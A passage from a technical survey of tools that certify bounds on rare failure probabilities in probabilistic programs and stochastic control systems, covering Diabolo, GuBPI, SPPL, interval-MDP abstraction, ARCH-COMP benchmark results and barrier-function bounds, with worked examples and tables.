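| Adding uniform draws, Q2 | 0.9375 to 1.0000 | 15 s | 0.9995 to 1.0000 | 9 s | 0.9999 |
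| Random box walk | 0.9462 to 1.0000 | 174 s | 0.9801 to 1.0000 | 26 s | 0.9999 |
| Growing walk, Q1 | 0.0023 to 0.0024 | 33 s | 0.0023 to 0.0023 | 7 s | 0.0023 |
| cav-ex-5, Q1 | 0.5768 to 0.6374 | 230 s | 0.8251 to 0.9351 | 33 s | 0.9098 |

The second query comes closest to certifying a rare event. If its condition described safe behaviour, the polynomial method would have proved a failure probability of at most 0.0005, which is 500 times a 10^-6 limit. But the true failure probability, estimated by simulation, is about 10^-4, so the bound is within a factor of about five of the best possible one. This result doesn't show how the method would perform on an event rarer than 10^-6.

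The last query in the table exposed a bug in GuBPI. The program has no weights and stops with probability 1, so its normalising constant must be exactly 1, but GuBPI's upper bound on the constant was 0.6981. Wang and colleagues suspected that the tool had left out some valid runs and reported the problem to its developers, who fixed it. The same check is easy to apply to any program that has no weights and stops with probability 1. Such a bug is dangerous in a safety proof because the missing runs might be the ones that fail.

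The polynomial method also has numerical problems. In the pedestrian program, some of its upper bounds near a starting distance of 3 km were negative, which is impossible for a probability. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, which works with approximate arithmetic. An error large enough to make a bound negative could also turn a true probability of 2×10^-6 into an upper bound of 5×10^-7, and nobody could tell from the output. Checking the final inequalities in exact arithmetic, as certificate checkers do for finite models, would catch such errors.

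The bounds also include a deliberate approximation error. The normal density isn't a polynomial, so the method replaces it with a polynomial that differs from it by at most 10^-5 and widens the bounds to compensate. This error is negligible for the probabilities in the table, but it is ten times the 10^-6 threshold, and a proof about a rare event would usually need a closer fit.

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) covers programs with discrete draws. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (2025) cites GuBPI and covers only continuous programs. In deductive verification, a person usually proposes the bounding function and software checks it. This could help with rare events, because an engineer who knows how a system fails may suggest a function that an automatic search would miss.

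## Bounding or computing posteriors of discrete programs

If every variable in a program holds a whole number, software can store the exact probability of each value and doesn't need boxes or polynomials. Loops with no fixed limit are then the main difficulty, because the list of possible values never ends. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong) presents Diabolo, a tool with two methods for such loops. Diabolo calculates with exact fractions, so rounding can't invalidate its bounds.

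### Treating unfinished runs as unknown

The first method, residual mass, unrolls each loop u times and computes those passes exactly. It treats the outcome of any run still in the loop after that as unknown. As in truncation, the lower bound on an event's probability leaves these runs out, and the upper bound adds their total probability, the residual mass.

For example, suppose a program flips a fair coin until it gets tails and counts the heads. A run is unfinished after u passes only if every flip came up heads, which has probability 2^-u. After 20 passes, that probability is 9.5×10^-7. Runs that have finished by then have at most 19 heads, so this proves that the probability of getting 20 or more is below 10^-6.

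If a run instead stays in the loop with probability 0.9523 at each pass, the unfinished mass after u passes is 0.9523^u, which falls below 10^-6 after 283 passes. The tail of one benchmark, a randomised search, decays at about this rate. Some loops finish far more slowly. A walker who starts one step from home and moves left or right with equal probability at each pass eventually gets home with probability 1, but is still walking after u passes with probability about 0.8/√u. Getting that below 10^-6 would take about 640 billion passes.

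Conditioning makes the upper bound looser. Zaiser and colleagues use a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel as an example. You throw a die until you get a six, and every throw turns out to be even. The expected number of throws is 1.5, because long runs are likely to include an odd number. Many people answer three, as if the die had only three faces.

The posterior probability of needing more than 13 throws is 3^-13, or 6.3×10^-7. The unfinished mass after 13 passes is the same, but three-quarters of the unfinished runs will later throw an odd number and drop out. Diabolo can't use this fact, so it counts all of them in the numerator. Dividing by the normalising constant, 0.25, gives an upper bound of 2.5×10^-6, four times the true value. The bound falls below 10^-6 after 15 passes.

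Two extra passes add almost no computation here. But if the observations had probability 10^-6, certifying a posterior probability of 10^-6 would require the unfinished mass to be below 10^-12. That would take 40 passes instead of 20 at the coin's rate of decay, and 566 at a rate of 0.9523.

### Geometric bounds

Residual mass adds the same amount to the upper bound for every event. After 20 passes of the coin loop, the upper bound on "at least 40 heads" is 9.5×10^-7, although the true probability is 9×10^-13. Residual mass also gives no upper bound on the average number of heads, because an unfinished run might end with any number.

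The second method finds a bound that keeps shrinking as the count grows. It looks for a list of masses, ν, that may add up to more than 1 but is at least as large as the loop's starting distribution at every value. Zaiser and colleagues call such a list a contraction invariant if one pass through the loop turns ν into at most c times ν at every value, for some c below 1. Two passes then leave at most c² times ν, and so on. The total mass that ever leaves the loop is at most the part of ν that leaves at the first test, multiplied by 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c).

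In the coin loop, let ν assign mass 0.6^n to n heads. Each pass halves the mass and adds one head, so the new mass at n is 0.5 × 0.6^(n−1), which is 5/6 of the old mass. This gives c = 5/6 and a multiplier of 6. Half of ν exits the loop at each test, so the probability of exactly n heads is at most 6 × 0.5 × 0.6^n = 3 × 0.6^n. Summing from n upwards bounds the probability of at least n heads by 7.5 × 0.6^n, which is below 10^-6 for n ≥ 31.

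A mass of 0.51^n decays faster, but c is then about 0.98 and the multiplier is 51. The bound is 25.5 × 0.51^n, which certifies 10^-6 from 27 heads upwards. At n = 0 the bound is 25.5, which is useless for a probability of 0.5. The user therefore has to tell Diabolo what to optimise, such as the average or the rate of decay.

The two methods work well together. Without unrolling, the best geometric bound on the average number of heads is 11.09, while the true average is 1. The bound drops to 1.006 when Diabolo first unrolls the loop 30 times and applies the geometric bound only to the remaining runs. Zaiser and colleagues prove that, once a geometric bound exists, its error shrinks exponentially with the number of unrollings. Unrolling usually doesn't change the geometric bound's rate of decay.

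For a general program, Diabolo allows any masses at small values and requires a fixed rate of decay in each variable beyond those values. The conditions on ν then become polynomial inequalities. A numerical optimiser solves them, and Diabolo checks the solution with exact fractions.

A geometric bound can't exist if the loop's expected running time is infinite, as it is for the walker. The bounds also don't capture how variables move together. In one test program, two counters rise together and then fall together until both are 0. Diabolo can't represent the fact that they are always equal, so its upper bound on the final average is 0.007 instead of 0.

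### Results on 43 programs

Zaiser and colleagues collected 43 programs with loops, 29 from other tools' collections and 14 of their own. Diabolo found geometric bounds for 37 of them, each within three seconds. One program timed out. The other five seem to have no such bound, and at least three of these have an infinite expected running time.

The selection somewhat favours Diabolo because it excludes programs that need common features Diabolo's language lacks: continuous distributions (15 programs), comparisons between two variables (7), negative numbers (4) and multiplication (1).

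They then tried to bound an expected value in each of the 37 programs, with a five-minute limit. For 23 of them, the reported upper and lower bounds differ by less than 1 per cent. The table shows one of these and several harder cases.

| Program | True expected value | Certified bounds | Unrollings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin made from a biased one | 0.5 | 0.4999 to 0.5001 | 30 | 0.03 s |
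| Collecting five coupons | 11.41 | 11.41 to 11.56 | 80 | 48 s |
| Randomised search | 20 | 19.98 to 26.79 | 200 | 2.3 s |
| Random walk, one dimension | 2 | 1.999 to 2.542 | 70 | 1.5 s |
| Random walk, two dimensions | Unknown | 7.394 to 100.4 | 70 | 80 s |
| Random walk, three dimensions | Unknown | 9.443 to 685,000 | 30 | 290 s |

These random walks drift towards home, so they have finite averages, but many runs are long. In three dimensions, Diabolo's best rate of decay was 0.9812 per step. If the unfinished mass really shrinks that slowly, more than half of it is left after 30 passes, and the loose geometric bound must cover all of what is left. The computation had used almost all of its five minutes, so it could not have unrolled much further.

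Zaiser and colleagues compared Diabolo with GuBPI, the tool for continuous programs, by setting both to produce the same bounds on three small programs, using residual mass in Diabolo. Diabolo was between about 120 and 200,000 times as fast. GuBPI took 0.7 seconds on the coin loop and Diabolo took 0.006. The times were 90 and 0.002 seconds on a one-dimensional random walk, and 156 and 0.0008 seconds on the die puzzle. GuBPI handles many programs that Diabolo can't express, but its generality slows it down on simple ones.

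Polar, another tool for loops, computes expected values exactly. Of the 18 programs it could in principle solve, it finished 11 within five minutes, and Diabolo bounded 16. Polar doesn't support conditioning, so it can't compute posteriors.

### A certified bound below 10^-6

One of the 37 programs, brp_obs, involves an event far rarer than one in a million. The program is a version of the bounded retransmission protocol with an observation added. The true expected value is 4.989×10^-10, and Diabolo computed bounds of 4.989×10^-10 and 1.489×10^-9 in 0.61 seconds.

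The program comes from *Exact Bayesian Inference for Loopy Probabilistic Programs using Generating Functions* (Klinkenberg et al., 2023). It models a sender that transmits a random number of packets, one on average. Each attempt fails with probability 0.01, and the sender gives up after five failures on the same packet. The program conditions on the observation that all packets except the last nine arrived at the first attempt.

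The expected value is almost certainly that of the number of failed attempts on the current packet, though Zaiser and colleagues don't specify the variable. This number ends at 5 if the sender gives up and at 0 otherwise, so its expected value is five times the probability of giving up. Klinkenberg and colleagues calculated that probability as 9.979×10^-11, which gives an expected value of 4.989×10^-10.

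An upper bound on the average of a non-negative whole number also bounds the probability that the number is at least 1, because every run in which it is at least 1 adds at least that run's probability to the average. The probability that the sender gives up is therefore at most 1.489×10^-9, about 670 times below a 10^-6 limit. Each failing run adds five times its probability, so the bound can be divided by five, which gives 3×10^-10. This is three times the true value, but more than tight enough to show that the probability is below 10^-6.

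The interval's width, 10^-9, is close to 2^-30, the probability that the sender has at least 30 packets to send. Diabolo unrolled the loop 30 times, so most of the width probably comes from runs with at least 30 packets. If so, unrolling it 40 times would make the interval about a thousand times narrower.

This result is evidence that an automatic tool can certify a posterior probability below 10^-6, but the program has only two variables and nine statements. The observation also has little effect, because it rules out only about two runs in 100,000, so the normalising constant is almost 1. Observing a file of exactly 1,000 packets would be a harder test. The loop would need at least 1,000 passes, and the observation would have a probability of about 5×10^-5, so certifying a posterior below 10^-6 would require showing that the joint probability is below 5×10^-11.

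A finite-model tool should also handle brp_obs. If the model stops at 40 packets, it has about 200 states and an escape probability of about 10^-12.

Klinkenberg and colleagues solved the program exactly with their tool, Prodigy. Prodigy represents a distribution as a generating function, a formula in which the coefficient of X^n is the probability of the value n. For the coin loop, the generating function is 1/(2 − X), a short formula that encodes infinitely many probabilities. The answer for brp_obs is a single fraction rather than an interval.

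For programs with loops, however, the user has to write a loop-free program that is meant to be equivalent, and Prodigy then proves or refutes the equivalence. For brp_obs, the user could leave one probability blank, and Prodigy computed it as 10^-10. This took 78 seconds with the faster of two algebra libraries and timed out with the other. Writing the loop-free program requires a good understanding of how the loop behaves, and some loops may have no equivalent that Prodigy's language can express.

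### Exact engines for programs with bounded loops

If every loop has a fixed limit, an engine can often compute the posterior exactly without help. *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein, 2020) introduces Dice, a language that does this for discrete programs. Dice turns a program into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the program's runs, weights each solution by the probability of its run, and adds up the weights. It stores the formula as a decision diagram in which repeated parts appear only once, so it can sum over a huge number of runs without listing them. Dice doesn't support unbounded loops or recursion.

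SPPL (Saad et al., 2020) also accepts continuous variables. It translates a program into a graph of sums and products. A sum combines alternative cases, a product combines independent parts, and each end point holds the distribution of one variable. To find the probability of an event, SPPL evaluates the end points and combines the results.

Sharing repeated parts reduces the graph for a model of a sequence with hidden states from 2.9×10^16 nodes to 1,787. The saving depends on the variables being largely independent. In the worst case the graph grows exponentially, and exact inference is NP-hard even for programs with only true-or-false variables.

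Saad and colleagues tested SPPL on rare events in a standard Bayesian network, a graph of variables that influence one another. They give the logarithms of three of the probabilities as −12.73, −14.48 and −17.32. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about 3×10^-6, 5×10^-7 and 3×10^-8. They can't be base-10 logarithms, because a sampler got close to the second value in 180 seconds, which no sampler of that kind could do for an event of probability 10^-14.

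SPPL answered each query in under two milliseconds on a laptop processor. The sampler, which counted how often the event occurred, hadn't converged on the first or third value when its time ran out. Two of the three events are rarer than 10^-6, so for a model that SPPL can express, the probability of an event below the threshold needn't be harder to compute than that of a common one.

The third engine, PSI, uses computer algebra to solve the sums and integrals that define the posterior. It accepts more programs than SPPL, which could express only 14 of PSI's 21 benchmarks. But PSI sometimes returns a formula with unsolved integrals. The table shows total times on problems that both engines accept, with ten data sets per problem.

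| Problem | Random variables | SPPL | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 785 | 84 s | 244 s |
| Clinical trial | 104 | 31 s | 1,073 s |
| Switching process, 3 steps | 10 | 0.5 s | 1,829 s |
| Switching process, 100 steps | 301 | 74 s | Out of memory |

Saad and colleagues chose problems that suit SPPL, so the table provides little information about programs in general. It does show that hundreds of variables can be manageable if the model has the right structure.

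PSI's running time was also hard to predict. On a model of student interviews, PSI took between 64 and 1,890 seconds depending on the data, while SPPL took about 8 seconds each time.

SPPL is fast because it restricts the language. A new variable may depend on only one continuous variable, so a program can't add two noisy measurements or test whether one exceeds the other. SPPL checked the fairness of five decision-tree classifiers, each on three models of the population, and took at most 0.12 seconds per check. It couldn't express the neural networks in the same benchmark collection, because each unit in a neural network combines several inputs.

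SPPL also requires the parameters of a distribution to have finitely many possible values. Users can get around this by dividing a continuous parameter into, for example, ten ranges and replacing each range with its average. The answer is then exact for the new program but isn't a bound for the original. Certifying a bound for the original would require bounding the error from the approximation, which for a rare event could easily be larger than the probability itself.

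The next table sets out what each tool computes and which programs it excludes.

| Tool | Result | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | Exact probabilities | Continuous variables, variables with infinitely many values, unbounded loops |
| SPPL | Exact probabilities | Unbounded loops, functions of several continuous variables, parameters with infinitely many values |
| PSI | Exact formula, if the algebra succeeds | Unbounded loops |
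| Polar | Exact averages | Conditioning, nested loops, branches that depend on a variable with infinitely many values |
| Prodigy | Exact distribution | Continuous variables, loops for which the user can't supply a replacement |
| Diabolo, residual mass | Bounds on probabilities | Continuous variables, negative numbers, multiplication |
| Diabolo, geometric | Bounds on probabilities and averages | The same, and loops without a geometric bound |

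An exact method can still return a wrong result. Klinkenberg and colleagues ran a newer version of PSI on a model of a telephone operator, and its faster mode gave every outcome a probability of 0. Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 would expose this error, just as it exposed GuBPI's bug.

The probability that a normally distributed variable exceeds a limit usually can't be written as a fraction, so an engine that outputs it as a number has to round it. The rounding error should be negligible for the probabilities in SPPL's rare-event test.

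### Work since Diabolo

*Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (2026) points out that contraction invariants can't prove every true bound. It treats them as a special case of occupation invariants, which concern the expected number of times a loop visits each state.

The coin loop shows why this is an improvement. The program starts with 0 heads, so it visits that state once. It reaches each later count half as often as the one before, so the expected number of visits to n heads is 2^-n. Half of the visits end the loop, which gives the exact probability of n heads, 2^-(n+1). Claimed visit counts are valid upper bounds if the count at each state is at least the starting mass there plus the mass that one pass brings in. The values 2^-n meet this condition with equality. A contraction invariant can't decay that fast, because c would have to be 1. The visit counts therefore certify 10^-6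 from 20 heads upwards, compared with 27 and 31 for the two contraction invariants above.

The tools in this section bound the values that variables have when a program stops. A safety requirement often concerns the whole run, for example that a temperature never exceeds its limit. If the program stops, its author can add a variable that records whether the limit was ever exceeded, but a controller meant to run indefinitely has no final state to examine. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends posterior inference to such requirements. Given observations, its method bounds the probability that an entire run satisfies a condition such as "never overheats" or "always recovers eventually", and automatically searches for certificates that prove the bounds.

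## Bounding continuous-state systems by dividing the state space into cells

Many tools bound the failure probability of a continuous system, such as the water tower, by dividing the state space into cells and solving the resulting interval MDP.

### Building an interval MDP

Suppose x is a room's temperature minus its target. Each step halves x and then adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The room fails if x rises above 0.6 or falls below -0.6 within two steps.

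1. The software divides the range from −0.6 to 0.6 into six cells of width 0.2 and adds one extra state for failure.

2. It bounds the probability of moving between each pair of cells. From x = 0, the probability of landing between 0.2 and 0.4 is 0.023. From x = 0.2, it is 0.157. The transition from the cell "0 to 0.2" to the cell "0.2 to 0.4" therefore gets the interval from 0.023 to 0.157. If the system has a controller, the software repeats this for every control input.

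3. It solves the resulting interval MDP by value iteration. At each cell, many sets of transition probabilities fit the intervals and add up to 1. Choosing the set with the highest failure probability in every pass gives an upper bound, and choosing the one with the lowest gives a lower bound.

If the room starts anywhere between 0 and 0.2, its true failure probability is at most 7.2×10^-7. The interval MDP gives an upper bound of 8.1×10^-6, so the room meets a 10^-6 requirement but this bound is too loose to prove it. Two passes solve this model completely, so the excess is entirely abstraction gap, with no contribution from the iteration tolerance.

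The bound is too high because the worst case assumes several values of the room's state x at once. In the same step, it uses x = 0.2 for the chance of a jump upwards and x = 0 for the chance of a jump downwards. If x then lands between 0.2 and 0.4, the next step treats it as 0.4. Halving the width of the cells lowers the bound to 1.9×10^-6, which is still too high.

### The cost of smaller cells

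Dividing one variable into twelve intervals gives only twelve cells, but doing the same for each of seven variables gives about 36 million cells and 1.3×10^15 pairs of cells. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) identifies memory as the main bottleneck, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables and the transition table grows with the square of the number of cells.

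When the noise in each variable is independent, the software shrinks the table by storing a separate set of intervals for each variable, such as bounds on the chance that the first temperature lands in each of its twelve ranges. The seven-variable example then needs 84 intervals per cell and input instead of 36 million.

Storing the variables separately also makes the bounds tighter. Suppose a vehicle's position and speed each end up "high" with probability between 0.4 and 0.5, independently of each other. Multiplying the limits gives at most 0.25 for "both high" and at most 0.30 for "high position, low speed". If only these products are stored, a worst-case calculation can use both maximums together and give a high position a probability of 0.55, although its limit is 0.5. Keeping the original intervals prevents this. To save time, the software finds the worst case one variable at a time,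 which can make the bound slightly pessimistic, but it is still valid.

The software must still store and update a value for every cell, so the exponential growth remains. Mathiesen and colleagues report success probabilities of at least 0.95 on systems with six and seven variables, where existing tools returned trivial bounds. This is a big improvement, but the failure probability could still be as high as 0.05, 50,000 times a 10^-6 limit.

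### What IMPaCT's 10^-6 refers to

The tool IMPaCT builds interval MDPs in parallel on CPUs and GPUs. For requirements with an unlimited horizon, it uses interval iteration with what Abate and colleagues call an error bound of 10^-6. This is the tolerance of the iteration, not the accuracy of the final probability. It doesn't cover the abstraction gap, which made the bound in the room example eleven times too high.

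Abate and colleagues report IMPaCT's model sizes, memory use and runtimes, but no certified probabilities, so readers can't tell from its results how wide the abstraction gap is. On a vehicle benchmark with three variables and 7,938 cells, IMPaCT took about 49 minutes to calculate the transition intervals but only a little over two minutes to solve the model. On a small robot benchmark with 1,681 cells and 441 inputs, it needed 8.84 GB for a table of transition limits. A tool that implements the method of Mathiesen and colleagues needed 0.39 GB with the same numbers of cells and inputs.

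IMPaCT also slows down on models with states that the system never leaves. In a package-delivery benchmark, it took 691 seconds to solve for the outward trip and 20 seconds to solve for the return. Abate and colleagues attribute the slow case to IMPaCT not grouping such states beforehand, as other tools do to handle end components.

### The ARCH-COMP competition

These figures come from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Hybrid systems combine continuous change with switches between modes. One of the competition's groups covers stochastic models. The teams choose their own grids and may simplify a benchmark that their tool can't handle. They also use different computers, so the runtimes are only roughly comparable.

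*ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2021) shows how run time grows with dimension on a chain of variables in which each one drives the next. StocHy, which can build interval MDPs, took 4.8 seconds with two variables and 3,226 seconds with three. For AMYTISS, which builds ordinary MDPs and adds a separate error bound, the run time rose from 8.7 to 67 seconds. SReachTools handled up to 10,000 variables in under a minute, but with a method that learns from samples instead of using a grid.

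Two years later, the *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (2023) still described stochastic tools as at an early stage compared with tools for systems without randomness. It concentrated on collecting minimal benchmarks that all the stochastic tools could run. The group held no competition in 2024, and six tools took part in 2025.

The 2025 edition seems to be the latest for this group, because EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), the list of papers from the next competition, includes no report on stochastic models. Two tools for stochastic systems appear in other categories. One, StochasticBarrier.jl, took part in the category for piecewise constant dynamics, whose *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) came out on 3 July. Research on the technique continues outside the competition, for example in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026).

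### IntervalMDP.jl in 2025

The most informative results from 2025 are for IntervalMDP.jl, the tool that implements the method of Mathiesen and colleagues, because Abate and colleagues report both its lower bounds and their distance from the upper bounds. Their mean error is the absolute width between the two bounds, averaged over all starting cells. The table gives probabilities of meeting the requirement, so a high lower bound is good. The times cover finding a controller and its lower bound.

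| Benchmark | Variables | Cells | Time | Best lower bound | Mean lower bound | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot, reach a target | 2 | 441 | 4 s | Not given | 99.99% | 0.007% |
| Patrol robot, also avoid an obstacle | 2 | 1,681 | 9 s | 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 0.8 s | 99.98% | 34.31% | 65.69% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 17 s | 47.25% | 29.19% | 63.70% |
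| Building, small | 4 | 1,225 | 0.1 s | 8.12% | 6.20% | 24.67% |
| Building, large | 7 | 4,915,200 | 6,396 s | Below 10^-10 | Below 10^-10 | Over 99.99% |
| Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 89,761 s | 0 | 0 | Not given |

The patrol robot has the tightest bounds, and its model is unusually favourable. The robot can cross half of its arena in one step, and it has unlimited time, so it can try again whenever it misses the target. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.87 and the cells are 1 or 0.5 wide, so the robot has fairly similar chances of landing in any given place from any point in the same cell.

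Even here, a mean error of 0.007 per cent is an absolute width of 7×10^-5, seventy times the 10^-6 threshold. The width at a particular starting cell could be larger than this mean.

AMYTISS analysed the same robot and obstacle and reported a success probability of 0.81. With a coarser grid for positions and inputs, the figure for that robot fell to 0.65. These numbers aren't comparable with IntervalMDP.jl's 99.98 per cent, because AMYTISS supports only requirements with a time limit and the benchmark's requirement has none.

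### Why some of the bounds are vacuous

The anaesthesia benchmark requires a patient's drug concentrations to stay within limits for ten steps. The mean lower bound and the mean error add up to 1, so the upper bound must be practically 1 from every starting cell. Averaged over all starting cells, the interval runs from 0.34 to 1. The best lower bound, 0.9998, is useful for one part of the safe set but still allows a failure probability of 2×10^-4.

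Abate and colleagues don't explain this width, but a likely cause is the grid, which has only twelve cells along the first axis. If the state can move one cell per step in the worst case, as it can when cells are large compared with the real movement, it can cross most of the safe set in ten steps. The benchmark itself probably isn't the cause, because StocHy had a maximum abstraction error of 0.02 on a version of it in 2021.

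The Van der Pol oscillator has only two variables, but its equations stretch some cells. The change in the second variable depends on the square of the first. Before noise is added, a cell spanning 4 to 4.2 on both axes maps to values of the second variable between −3.2 and −2.4. The cell is 0.2 tall and its image is 0.8 tall, so the worst case is taken over at least four cells. This happens at every step and probably accounts for much of the 63.70 per cent error. Some of the low safety probability is real, because the oscillator leaves the safe set in one step from the corner at (5, 5).

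The seven-variable vehicle has to park in a target area. Abate and colleagues explain that no cell lies completely inside the target, so the software can't guarantee arrival from any cell. The grid divides each of the two position axes, which span 24 units, into six cells 4 units wide. The target is 1.5 units wide, according to the 2021 description of this benchmark. With this grid, the lower bound was certain to be zero before the 25-hour computation began.

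Sixteen cells on each position axis would fit the target exactly but would raise the total from 157,500 to 1.12 million. If the time grew only in proportion to that total, the same computation would take more than a week. In 2021, AMYTISS processed a grid with as many combinations of cell and input in 825 seconds, but Abate and colleagues gave no probability for that run.

For the large building, the requirement is to keep one room within half a degree of 20°C for six steps. Abate and colleagues don't say why the lower bound is almost zero, but their equations suggest two causes. One is that the noise is tiny compared with the cells. In the controlled room, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.004 degrees, while the cells are 0.1 degrees wide, and the seventh variable has no noise. Whether the temperature crosses into the next cell then depends almost entirely on where in its cell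 it started, so the probability of crossing can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within one cell.

The other is the edge of the grid. The method treats leaving the gridded region as a failure, even in variables that the requirement doesn't mention. The grid covers 18 to 22 degrees for the third and fourth variables, but in the printed equations both fall by about 0.35 degrees per step from 20. A run that starts with either of them at 19.7 leaves the grid within six steps, however well the controller manages the room. In the finite model's worst case, they fall faster, by a whole cell of 0.5 degrees per step, so a run that starts with either of them below 21 leaves the grid within six steps.

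These two effects don't fully explain why the bound is also near zero at the warmest starting cells. There may also be a modelling problem, since Abate and colleagues mention confusion across implementations over which equations are correct for this building.

### Reducing the model first

For the same buildings, SySCoRe first replaces the four-variable or seven-variable model with a two-variable model, then divides the smaller model's state space into millions of cells. It proves that the two models can run side by side so that their outputs stay within a distance ε of each other, except with probability at most δ at each step. A controller that keeps the small model inside a slightly narrower temperature band then works for the original, and the software subtracts the effect of δ from the guaranteed probability.

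On the seven-variable building, SySCoRe certified a success probability of 0.973 from the best starting state, using 9 million cells and taking 71 seconds. It also certified 0.973 on the four-variable building, using 4 million cells and taking 40 seconds. Over two longer horizons, the certified probability fell to 0.962 and 0.954 for the seven-variable building, and to 0.958 and 0.847 for the four-variable building.

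IntervalMDP.jl and SySCoRe solved different problems, so their sharply different results aren't directly comparable. On the four-variable building, where the results were 8.12 per cent and 97.3 per cent, IntervalMDP.jl had to control the temperature in two zones and SySCoRe in only one. On the seven-variable building, both controlled one temperature for six steps, but IntervalMDP.jl also had to keep the other six variables inside its grid.

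The 2021 results for the buildings came from earlier versions of the tools and a different mix of settings.

| Tool and year | Four variables | Seven variables |
|---|---|---|
| StocHy, 2021 | At least 0.99 ± 0.05 | At least 0.8 ± 0.23 |
| AMYTISS, 2021 | About 0.99 | About 0.8 |
| SySCoRe, 2021 | Not tested | 0.9035 |
| SySCoRe, 2025 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| IntervalMDP.jl, 2025 | 0.0812, two zones | Below 10^-10 |

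SySCoRe's shortfall from 1 seems to be almost entirely approximation error. On the four-variable building, δ was 0.0054. Staying within the band at six consecutive times involves five steps, and 1 − 5 × 0.0054 is exactly SySCoRe's result of 0.973. Without one stage of the reduction, δ doubled and the result was 0.946, which is 1 − 5 × 0.0108. The real failure probability could therefore be far below 0.027. But to certify 10^-6 over the same five steps, δ would have to be at most 2×10^-7, which is 27,000 times smaller than 0.0054.

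### Two tests near one in a million

None of the 2025 requirements for these grid-based tools was a rare-event test. In 2021, however, Abate and colleagues tested AMYTISS on a benchmark for which a formula gives the true probability. A quantity starts at 1 and follows geometric Brownian motion, a model of random growth often used for share prices. The event is that the quantity reaches a given level within one second. They tested ten levels, and the table shows five of them.

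| Level | True probability | AMYTISS upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12.27 | 0.1 | 0.1401 |
| 33.04 | 0.01 | 0.0180 |
| 69.09 | 10^-3 | 0.0080 |
| 351.4 | 10^-6 | 0.0409 |
| 1,717 | 10^-10 | 0.2010 |

At a true probability of one in a million, the upper bound is about 41,000 times too high. Beyond the third level, the bound rises as the event gets rarer, because a higher level means a larger range to divide into cells. Abate and colleagues conclude that abstraction methods could not yet handle rare events efficiently. If the excess shrank in proportion to cell width, bringing it down to 10^-6 would take about 41,000 times as many cells, even though this system has only one variable. AMYTISS analysed a version of the system that moves in fixed time steps, so strictly its bounds don't cover a brief crossing between two steps.

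ProbReach produced a bound below 10^-6 on another 2021 benchmark, which models a sewage plant whose storage buffer may overflow during heavy rain. Only the rain's duration is random, so ProbReach must find which durations cause an overflow and bound their total probability. For the largest buffer, it returned an upper bound of 9.15×10^-7 in 33 seconds. A software bug prevented it from computing lower bounds, but Abate and colleagues say the upper bounds were sound.

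That claim needs some caution because the tool hpnmg computed a probability above ProbReach's upper bound for the same buffer. It used numerical integration and got 9.73×10^-7, with an estimated error of about 10^-12. The two results can't both be right for the same model, but the tools used different translations of the plant, and ProbReach's version needed an extra mode, which may explain the discrepancy. Both values are only just below 10^-6, and one simulation gave 1.05×10^-6 with a margin of 10 per cent, so a small difference in translation could move the result across the threshold.

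## Bounding failure of neural controllers with barrier functions and supermartingales

The grid tools in the previous section replace a continuous system with a finite model, which adds an abstraction gap. A barrier function works directly on the continuous system. It assigns each state a non-negative number that is low where the system starts and high in the unsafe set. If this number isn't expected to rise much during a run, the run is unlikely to reach the unsafe set. The same method works for systems controlled by neural networks, and it has produced the published results closest to a 10^-6 guarantee for such controllers.

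### The barrier bound

Call the function B. The bound for a run of T steps depends on three more numbers:

- γ is the largest value of B at any starting state.
- λ is the smallest value of B in the unsafe set.
- c is the most by which the expected value of B can grow in one step from any safe state.

Follow a run until it enters the unsafe set or completes T steps. B starts at γ or less and its expected value grows by at most c per step, so its expected value at the end is at most γ + cT. If the run fails with probability p, B ends at λ or more with that probability. B is never negative, so its expected value at the end is at least pλ. Therefore pλ ≤ γ + cT, which gives

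failure probability ≤ (γ + cT) / λ.

In the room from the previous section, each step halves the temperature error x and adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. If x starts between 0 and 0.2, the true probability that it leaves the range from −0.6 to 0.6 within two steps is at most 7.2×10^-7.

Let B be x², so γ is 0.04 and λ is 0.36. The expected value of B after one step is x²/4 + 0.01, which exceeds x² by at most 0.01, so c is 0.01. The bound is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17.

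The steeper function B = e^(34x²) gives a much tighter bound. With it, γ is 3.9, c is 1.2 and λ is about 207,000, so the bound is 3.1×10^-5, which is over 5,000 times lower than the bound from x² but still about 43 times the true value. The six-cell grid in the previous section gave a bound of 8.1×10^-6.

The term cT makes the bound grow with the horizon. Over 10,000 steps, the steeper function gives a bound of about 0.06, while the true failure probability is at most about 0.002.

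### What PRoTECT has certified

*PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) presents a tool that automatically searches for a polynomial barrier function B for systems with polynomial equations. To prove that an inequality holds at every state, the tool writes the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. In the room example with B = x², the difference for the growth condition is 3x²/4, which is a square. An optimiser searches for suitable coefficients. The tool searches several polynomial degrees in parallel and keeps the function with the best bound.

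Wooding and colleagues report safety probabilities to only two decimals, and five of their eight stochastic examples show 0.99. They also report γ, λ and c, from which a reader can calculate the bounds. The table lists the bounds calculated this way for six of the examples.

| System | Variables | T | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room, discrete time | 1 | 5 | 9.4×10^-8 | 0.5 s |
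| One room, continuous time | 1 | 5 | 2.3×10^-7 | 0.3 s |
| Two tanks | 2 | 5 | 1.2×10^-7 | 5 s |
| Three rooms | 3 | 3 | 3.4×10^-9 | 25 min |
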